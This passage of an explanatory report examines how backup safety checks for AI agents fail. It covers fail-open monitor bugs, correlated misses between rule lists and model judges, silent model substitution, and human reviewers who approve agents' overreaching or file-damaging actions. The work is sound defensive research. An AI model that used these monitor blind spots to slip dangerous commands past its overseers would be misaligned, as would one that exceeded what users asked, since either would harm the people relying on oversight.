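These systems had already been tested with fault injection, and the developers of Hadoop, the project behind two of them, had their own tool for it. But 77% of the 198 failures took more than one event to trigger, usually in a particular order, and 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. A tool that injects errors at random is unlikely to find the right sequence. Yuan and colleagues recommend working backwards from each piece of error-handling code to a test that reaches it. In an AI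 tool, that would mean finding every place where a check can time out, return garbled text or exceed its usage limit, and writing a test for each.

Such tests can need few machines, and three were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures. Gabrielson says that a test of Amazon's fallback would have needed many machines to fail together, probably because it involved a different type of fault. A mistake in the code shows up on a small system if the right events occur, but a shortage of capacity shows up only under something like full load, so companies need both kinds of test.

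Because Yuan and colleagues started from failures, the 92% figure is not the probability that error handling fails.

### Experiments on live services

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix tests its fallbacks on paying customers. One service stores where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, viewers should still be able to play a film, although they will have to find their place. To test this, Netflix's testing platform randomly picks 1% of users, for whom every call to that service fails, and another 1% as a control group. It then compares how many videos start successfully in each group.

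The engineers limit the harm an experiment can do. Experiments run on weekdays between nine and five, when staff are around to help. Together, the experiments may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and the platform stops an experiment early if customers are having too much trouble.

The experiments revealed several badly chosen timeouts and some services that were more important than their owners had intended. In one experiment, the platform delayed a service's answers by about 900 milliseconds. The program calling it had a fixed number of threads (ten by default), each of which could wait for only one answer at a time. If an answer normally takes 50 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 200 calls a second, but at 900 milliseconds they can handle only about 11. When no thread was free, the program rejected the call and used its fallback, and then for a while it used the fallback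 for every call. The solution was a shorter timeout. An experiment that made the service return errors immediately would probably have missed the problem, because a quick error frees the thread.

Basiri and colleagues do not report how many experiments they ran or how many fallbacks failed, so readers cannot calculate a probability of failure on demand from their results. The software that plans the automatic tests also skips any test it classifies as unsafe, for example because a service has no fallback or because someone already knows that its failure harms customers. Skipping these tests protects viewers, but it leaves out some of the places where problems are most likely, so the share of tests passed would make the system look more reliable than it is.

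Meta tests closer to full scale. *Defcon* (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) describes a kind of safe mode that switches off less important features when demand is at risk of exceeding capacity. For example, comments might appear in order of time instead of being ranked by a model. The system has three levels, intended to save about 5%, 10% and 20% of a product's demand.

Small trials on a fraction of users last between 15 minutes and 36 hours. Every quarter, Meta also switches the features off for all users of a service. In its hardest tests, it diverts traffic away from whole data centre regions at the busiest time of day, so the remaining regions have to carry the load. In one test, operators continued until a few requests per million began to fail, then switched on the second level. The system held, and they went on to divert all traffic from a second region.

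The same features saved somewhat less when tested under load, just after Meta had moved traffic between regions, because the caches in the new regions did not yet hold the data people wanted. The fallback was therefore less effective in the conditions where it would be needed, and a test on an ordinary day would have overstated its value.

On 27 October 2022, an unexpected rise in demand coincided with Facebook's daily peak. Staff switched on the mildest level at 6:35 a.m. and the next at 7:15, and restored everything at about 8:00. Facebook stayed up. It might have done so anyway, but demand was close to the level at which Meta expected overload.

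This readiness takes continual work. Switching off a feature may save less as the products change, so teams repeat the measurements at least every three months. Emergency staff rehearse with invented incidents. Meza and colleagues also gave the system a control tool that depends on as few other systems as possible, so that an outage is less likely to disable it. An AI company could copy much of this by putting all its agents into read-only mode for ten minutes at a busy hour and recording which ones switched.

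### Faults in AI agents and their checks

Mistakes in error handling are also common in AI agents. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. For each, they worked out what the program should check, without looking at the code, and then compared this with what the code did. Thirty of the 40 systems failed open in places, by substituting a default for a bad reply or passing a failure on as a normal result. Failing open explained 57 of the 130 cases in which the code allowed exactly what it should have forbidden.

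A backup gives no protection against a failure that an earlier layer hides from it. One example is an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The check asks a model whether, under a security policy, the tool should allow a proposed action, deny it or ask the user. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check returns "allow". Two later guards would block the action if a check crashed, but they don't act in these cases because they receive an ordinary approval.

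The same check can fail open in one way and closed in another. STORM, a system that researches and writes articles, uses a model to check whether a user's topic is appropriate. If the request to the model crashes, STORM rejects the topic. But it approves the topic if the model's reply begins with anything other than "No", even a lowercase "no". A test that only cut the connection would have found that the check fails closed and missed the case where it fails open.

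*AgentCheck* (2026), a toolkit for injecting faults into agents, tests how an agent responds when a tool silently returns nothing. The agent passes only if it treats the result as missing information rather than a negative finding. Safety checks need the same rule, because an empty reply from a monitor is not evidence that a command is safe.

Weng and colleagues found these faults mainly by reading code. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults while agents were working. Six models carried out 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. In some trials a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a call. In others it returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

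The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, sometimes because the tools produced real errors. They therefore noticed the wrong value itself in fewer than 58.8% of trials. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and others well behind today's best models, which may do better.

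These results suggest that relying on an agent to decide when to call for help would work fairly well when a tool reports an error, but much less well when the tool returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Noticing a fault also did not guarantee a good response. Models that reason at length before acting noticed fewer faults than similar models from the same family but changed their plans more often, and they recovered about equally well.

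Reading the logs afterwards may not reveal a failed safety check. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five systems of cooperating agents and asked language models to diagnose each fault from the logs. One fault forced a guardrail, an automated check on requests, to pass something it should have blocked. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in only 24.8% of cases, and the bypassed guardrail was almost never diagnosed. Supplying the log of a normal run for comparison did not solve this.

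This is probably because a wrong approval looks like any other approval, so the reader has to repeat the guardrail's job of judging the request. Zhang and colleagues tested only general-purpose models with no special training for the task, so a detector built for it might do better.

Kraishan's experiments and those of Zhang and colleagues covered noticing faults and recovering from them, but neither tested whether a second monitor took over when the first one failed. The AI equivalent of Meta's tests would be a much larger exercise that moved a whole fleet of agents to its backup at the busiest hour.

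### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not oblige them to have a backup or to test one under load. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus move the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

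The EU's rules for finance are stricter. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. All but the smallest must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and again after major changes to systems that support critical functions. The tests must include switching from the primary infrastructure to the backup. The Act covers information technology in general, so it should also apply to AI systems that a bank depends on.

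With yearly tests, a fault can still go undetected for months. At the earlier rate of one fault per thousand days, even a perfect yearly test leaves the backup faulty about 16% of the time. Meta's quarterly schedule would reduce that to about 4%.

### What injected faults leave untested

Testing tools can produce only some of the faults that occur in real use. In one experiment, Netflix made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. In a later real incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. The experiment had not covered this because the tool could produce only one type of error at each point. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017), an earlier description of the Netflix platform, reports that the platform could inject faults only into requests that began on a customer's device.

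Small experiments can also miss harm to small groups. If a fallback fails on one rare brand of television, the total number of videos started hardly changes, even if nobody with that television can watch anything. The same could happen with a backup monitor that works for common programming languages but fails for a rare one.

Most experiments are short, and many inject a fault only once. In Kraishan's trials, the tool worked normally again after a single failure. Real faults may last for hours or come and go. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) therefore distinguishes between permanent faults, brief faults and faults that return in bursts. Faults that return in bursts may be especially hard for a fallback to handle, since the system could keep switching back to a primary that is about to fail again.

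For AI checks, forcing the primary to fail can also make the backup look more reliable than it is, because the test includes cases that the primary would normally catch. Suppose a developer forces the primary monitor to approve a random selection of dangerous commands to see whether the backup catches them. In the earlier example with easy and hard commands, the backup would miss 5.9% of this selection, compared with 42.5% of the dangerous commands that reach it in real use. The forced approvals test whether commands reach the backup and whether its verdict can stop them. To estimate the conditional miss rate, the developer needs dangerous commands that the primary missed without being forced to approve them.

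## Measurements of whether two AI checks miss the same cases

Researchers can measure how often a backup misses what the primary has already missed by running both checks on the same labelled cases and comparing their mistakes. Knight and Leveson did this for ordinary software, using 27 versions of one program, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Recent studies of AI checks use much the same method for the same purpose.

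### Programs written separately

The 27 programmers were students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They all worked from the same specification, for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million test cases and counted any difference from a thoroughly tested reference program as a failure.

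Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Based on the published counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case about 1.8% of the time, roughly 26 times its usual rate. A second program would still have handled about 98% of the cases where the first failed, if something had detected the failure.

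About half of the faults affected two or more programs. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. But Knight and Leveson explained a few years later, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs, but affected the same inputs. Inspecting two checks for shared flaws is therefore a poor substitute for running them on the same cases. Critics had blamed the students' methods, but a NASA study of 20 programs, developed in a way closer to what the critics recommended, also found that failures were not independent.

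In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, varying the coding tool, model and programming language. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 27 never failed in a million further cases. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 cases, far more than the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points. There were 158 pairs of failing programs written with different tools, and in 87 of them both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

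Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. In each of the three programming languages, programs failed together on 419 cases, so voting probably removed nearly all the individual mistakes and left the one they shared.

### A rule list and four model judges

Yang applied the same kind of test to checks on AI agents. The study used 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. One check was a list of 174 text patterns that flag dangerous commands. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models from Anthropic. Each judge saw the proposed action and could allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. No attacker adapted to the checks.

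The rule list missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and the Opus judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 7 actions (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The Haiku judge also missed 10.5%, but 29 actions (5.2%) were missed by both Haiku and Opus, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang's counts can be turned into conditional miss rates by treating Opus as the primary monitor and each other check as its backup.

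| Backup | Missed among all 560 dangerous actions | Missed among the 59 that Opus missed | The same, counting "review" as a miss (61 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 75 (13.4%) | 7 (12%) | 7 (11%) |
| Haiku | 59 (10.5%) | 29 (49%) | 35 (57%) |
| Sonnet | 95 (17.0%) | 49 (83%) | 53 (87%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 (1.4%) | 6 (10%) | 27 (44%) |

The rule list is slightly worse than Haiku on the ordinary test, but as a backup to Opus it misses about a quarter as many actions as Haiku does. Sonnet would add very little as a backup, since it misses five out of six actions that get past Opus.

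With only 59 cases, the rule list's 12% could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 23%, and Haiku's 49% anywhere from about 36% to 63%. Yang tested whether the rule list and the judges were independent, using a criterion fixed in advance, but the data could not establish that they were. The rule list also had an advantage, because its developers had tuned it on 300 of the actions. None of the dangerous actions in that set got past both the rule list and a judge.

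To compare pairs of checks, Yang asks how many independent checks of the same average quality would miss as much as the pair does. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of equivalent layers is

n = ln P(both miss) / ln √(p₁p₂)

Opus and Haiku together are equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, independent layers. The rule list and Opus are equivalent to about 2.1. If requests for review count as misses, every pair of judges scores between 1.2 and 1.4, and the rule list paired with any one judge scores between 1.9 and 2.1. All four judges together are equivalent to only 1.65 independent layers.

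This measure can mislead when one check is much weaker than the other. Two checks with equal miss rates and completely overlapping misses score 1, but the lowest possible score rises as the miss rates move apart. Yang also tested a cruder list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Pairing that list with any of the judges would give a score of at least 1.83, even if the list caught nothing the judge missed. The conditional miss rate is harder to misread than either this measure or the correlation ρ.

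Some of the overlap between judges must come from actions that are hard for any model to assess, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts misses. The data therefore cannot show whether the judges also share a more specific weakness. A shared weakness in spotting disguised commands does not seem to explain the overlap, because two judges both missed these less often than other dangerous commands of similar difficulty.

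### Better scores that added nothing

Yang also measured what each check added to a group of three Anthropic judges. With requests for review counted as misses, the three judges together missed 32 dangerous actions. The rule list caught 28 of them, and GPT-5.5 caught 13.

Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly all the newly caught actions were already blocked by all four judges. The crude 50-pattern list scored very poorly, but it caught two or three of the actions that each group had missed.

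In the example with easy and hard commands, the backup also gained almost nothing from catching more of the easy ones. Yang tested only one extra set of rules, mostly on one kind of action, so other additions to a rule list may well do better.

### Requests for review and unfamiliar actions

GPT-5.5 looks like an excellent or a mediocre backup depending on whether sending an action to human review counts as catching it. It sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review, far more than any other check. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if these count as catches, which makes it easily the best judge, and 9.8% if they count as misses, much like Haiku and Opus. Yang found that changing how review was counted reversed five of the study's conclusions, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when review counted as a catch.

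Neither way of counting is always right. If the tool blocks an action until somebody approves it, a request for review at least prevents immediate harm. But the reviewer may still approve the action, and in Anthropic's study of Claude Code the paid testers refused only a small share of dangerous commands. Yang had no data on human reviewers. A developer should therefore record requests for review separately and measure how many of those actions people refuse.

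The rule list's performance also depended on the type of action. It missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of the two larger collections, but 52.9% (46 of 87) in the third, which covered areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software deployment. The rules were not written for that domain, and they failed there without an attacker trying to evade them. A backup with that miss rate would let through about half of what the primary check misses, even if the two fail independently.

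Yang's three collections all came from the project that had built the rule list, so Yang also tested the checks on 558 risky pieces of code from another team's collection. All the checks did badly. When review is counted as a miss, the rule list missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The rule list's misses still overlapped less with the judges' misses than the judges' did with each other, but pairings of the rule list with a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The near-independence in the main result may therefore not carry over to other collections.

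### When a different model answers

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for the Opus judge and sent it the actions in 112 batches, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 12 of the 50, the switch followed a refusal. In two, the log contained a sequence of model versions but no refusal. In the remaining 36, the only sign of the switch was the field that names the model behind each answer.

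Yang draws no conclusion about why this happened. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection on cloud services and similar work, compared with 32% of those in the collection used to tune the rules. A substitution can therefore be concentrated on one kind of action, and an operator who checks a few ordinary requests may not see it.

The main result held for both versions of Opus, as neither overlapped much with the rule list. But versions of the same model can behave very differently as monitors. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, while the newer Sonnet 5 had missed 95. Sonnet 4.6 was also much stricter, raising false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, where Sonnet 5 had raised four. How the judge received its tasks probably mattered too, because in an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6, it had missed 38 dangerous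 actions and raised only six false alarms.

If an operator's primary monitor runs on Opus 5 and the backup on Opus 4.8, a substitution like the one in Yang's study could go unnoticed and leave the same model doing both checks. The operator would still receive two verdicts and might be reassured when they agree. Recording which model produced each verdict makes the substitution easy to detect, and a trigger could then send the affected actions to a different check.

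### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

A backup from another company may overlap with the first check as much as one from the same company would. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that it overlapped with the other judges about as much as Anthropic's judges overlapped with each other.

Larger studies of general knowledge and reasoning also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture, and between more accurate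 models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer to questions that both had got wrong, so these percentages are not conditional miss rates. Two monitors that both allow a dangerous command have necessarily given the same wrong answer, which is why the useful measure for monitors is how often both are wrong.

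Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to remove the effect of accuracy from such comparisons. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so the researchers measured how far agreement exceeded chance. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty seemed to explain little of this trend.

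In the same study, Goel and colleagues asked models to judge whether other models' answers were correct. The judges were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A backup may therefore need to differ from the agent it checks as well as from the primary monitor. The researchers measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and they found a correlation but did not prove that similarity caused the generous marks.

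Most of the models in those two studies are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses, asking each model to pick the better one. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for equal miss rates from the theory of rarely used backups, one model would repeat about 60% of another's mistakes. Using models from different companies made no visible difference. When the researchers included three of Google's Gemini models, the correlation averaged 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within Google.

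Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas with independent errors this would be expected less than once. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The questions were chosen to include many on which people disagree, and the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared mistakes may come from models reading an ambiguous sentence the same way. Safety checks also face ambiguous cases, but the exact figures probably do not apply to them.

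In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) also found that seven layered safeguards around language models did not fail independently, and that the difficulty of the cases explained much of the overlap in their failures.

### Choosing a backup that is different enough

On this evidence, changing how a backup works helps more than changing who made it. A text pattern does not depend on a model's understanding of the command, so it can catch a plain "delete everything" that an AI judge's own reasoning has led it to accept. The backup also has to cover the work the agent does. Yang's rule list was a good backup on familiar actions but a poor one on cloud services, where it still used a different method from the judge but its rules did not cover the relevant actions.

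Trusted models are usually weaker than the models they replace or check. Hossain and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, openly available models. This seems to favour trusted models, but the small models were right only 66% of the time. These averages suggest that a small model would repeat about 43% of a leading model's mistakes. That is better than the 60% for another leading model, but not much better than a coin toss, which would repeat 50% because each question had two possible answers. The small model would also disagree with about a third of the leading model's correct answers.

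A low correlation can thus come from random error, which is not a useful kind of difference. A backup that blocks commands at random will stop some of the dangerous ones that the primary allowed, but it will also stop the same share of harmless ones. Developers who test possible backups on the primary's misses should therefore compare them at the same false-alarm rate. A weaker model might do well in such a test if its training has made it good at the particular task, but the small models in this experiment were general-purpose, so the experiment did not test this possibility.

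A backup could also differ from the primary by using different information. For example, the primary could read a command while the backup reads a list of the files the command would change. The backup could also enforce permissions, so that an agent without access to a database cannot delete it, regardless of any judge's verdict. Yang tested neither approach and names permission checks among the mechanisms that still need measurement.

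### What labelled test sets leave out

All these measurements depend on correctly labelled cases. A wrong label makes two correct checks appear to make the same mistake, and this matters most when the checks are accurate. Suppose that two judges each answer 96% of two-choice questions correctly and their mistakes are independent. If 4% of the labels are wrong, both judges will appear about 92% accurate, with a correlation of about 0.46 between their mistakes. The correlation reported for the leading models is not much higher, so wrong labels could account for a good part of it.

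Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by reversing up to 10% of them at random. The average correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226, but the test used ten much less accurate judges, whose real mistakes would have outnumbered the apparent mistakes created by the reversed labels. The collection in which Yang's rule list did worst had more carefully checked labels. A person relabelled all 224 original cases without seeing the first labels, and the developers discarded the 31 cases where the two labels differed. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes borderline cases, which are some of the most likely to be missed by both checks.

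Labelled sets also identify only the dangers that the labellers recognised. If the primary, the backup and the labellers all mistake a harmful action for a harmless one, the test counts both checks as correct. Yang's checks judged one action at a time, so the study could not measure how often two monitors both miss harm that develops over several harmless-looking steps.

Collecting misses from real use would avoid some of these problems, but it takes a lot of work. If one agent action in 10,000 is dangerous and the primary check misses 10% of those, a person reading randomly chosen approved actions would have to read about 100,000 to find one miss. Reading only the suspicious ones is much faster, but that sample contains few of the misses that looked harmless, and a backup is also likely to let those through.

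## Experiments on people asked to take over

When a tool escalates a case, the fallback is a person who may have done little but watch for weeks. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this job is hard. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be rare and difficult. Automation also removes the everyday work that kept operators in practice. An operator who takes over needs more skill than average, because something is probably wrong with the plant, but may by then have less.

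People asked to take over also lack knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge points out that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to step in at once doesn't have that time. Similarly, a programmer who gets a permission prompt two hours into an agent's session may not know why the agent is trying to delete a directory.

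Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Monitoring therefore has to be done by an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not reliably keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also compensate for a growing fault until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge recommends automatic systems that fail obviously.

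Bainbridge based the argument in her paper on other people's studies and experience. Researchers have since tested parts of it on drivers, pilots, doctors and, recently, people who supervise AI agents.

### Taking back the wheel

The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton. They had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with and without a distracting task, and repeatedly asked them to take control from the automation. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

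*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* emphasises this range over the average and criticises a trend towards designing handovers around the mean or median. If a designer sets the warning time at the median takeover time, half of drivers will be too slow.

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself. The slowest response in the experiment took more than twice as long, but nothing in the experiment was urgent, so some drivers may have taken their time. The regulation also does not rely on the driver alone, since the car stops itself if the driver does not respond. A coding tool could likewise fail closed when nobody answers in time.

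Taking back control is also easier than driving well afterwards. Drivers who get less warning tend to react sooner but handle the situation worse, and drivers taking over from automation do worse than those who were driving all along. Because a short reaction time can be a bad sign, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews how long drivers take, how long the situation allows them, and how the takeover turns out. Results on driving quality are hard to combine because, as Cao, Zhou and colleagues explain, researchers have measured it in many different ways.

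A human reviewer's response time can mislead in the same way. Clicking "approve" takes a second, but understanding the command may take several minutes.

### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

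The pilots could still handle the aircraft. They made few serious errors when they flew without the autopilot or the display that tells a pilot how to move the controls, although only two of them said they ever practised this.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had learned to do this thoroughly early in their careers, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

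The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that warns pilots of such failures.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

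Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time to avoid the consequences. Half of them set off the stall warning four or more times before dealing with the false airspeed readings.

Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. But their results fit a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The trainees' handling of the controls had barely declined, but their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

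Attention seems to matter as well as practice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked Casner's pilots what kind of thoughts they were having. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). This is discouraging for AI oversight, because a person who reviews an agent's commands has no controls to handle and relies almost entirely on the kind of skill that fades.

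### Doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors' unaided work before and after four Polish centres introduced such a tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In a three-month period afterwards, on days when the tool was off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. This was a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

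The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme at about the same time, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. The patients also changed somewhat, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that heavier workloads or different patients lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

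In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, and that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills they need when the AI is absent. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase was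 not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss.

An earlier three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

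Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to fallbacks, because an outage forces people to work alone while they are still used to having help, and recovering their skills some weeks later would be of little use.

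### People who review AI agents

In Anthropic's test of permission prompts in Claude Code, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In other recent experiments, people did better but still missed or approved a large share of what they should have stopped.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each write six small Python functions with a coding agent. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed the visible checks, and two had silent defects, meaning they passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

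A reviewer's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to when a second opinion is needed. The time spent on a task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Beginner programmers resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than others.

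*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested escalation more directly. It had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action, and approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. For another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and escalated the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions.

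Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter, although 70% of the remaining prompts were for actions people had not requested. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. The prompts described each action in the same words for everyone, without the model's reasons for escalating it, and a warning might have helped. Some approvals were reasonable, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. Without that action, the two groups still approved 32% and 40%.

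A third group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked about actions they had not requested, they approved two thirds.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. The software company Hyrax compares the two figures and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, but a plan at least gives them enough context to disagree.

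User review fails partly because of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt does not show what the script will do. Because all the reports involve damage, they cannot be used to estimate how often review works.

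Evidence on time pressure comes mainly from self-reports. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study did not measure how many dangerous actions they let through as a result.

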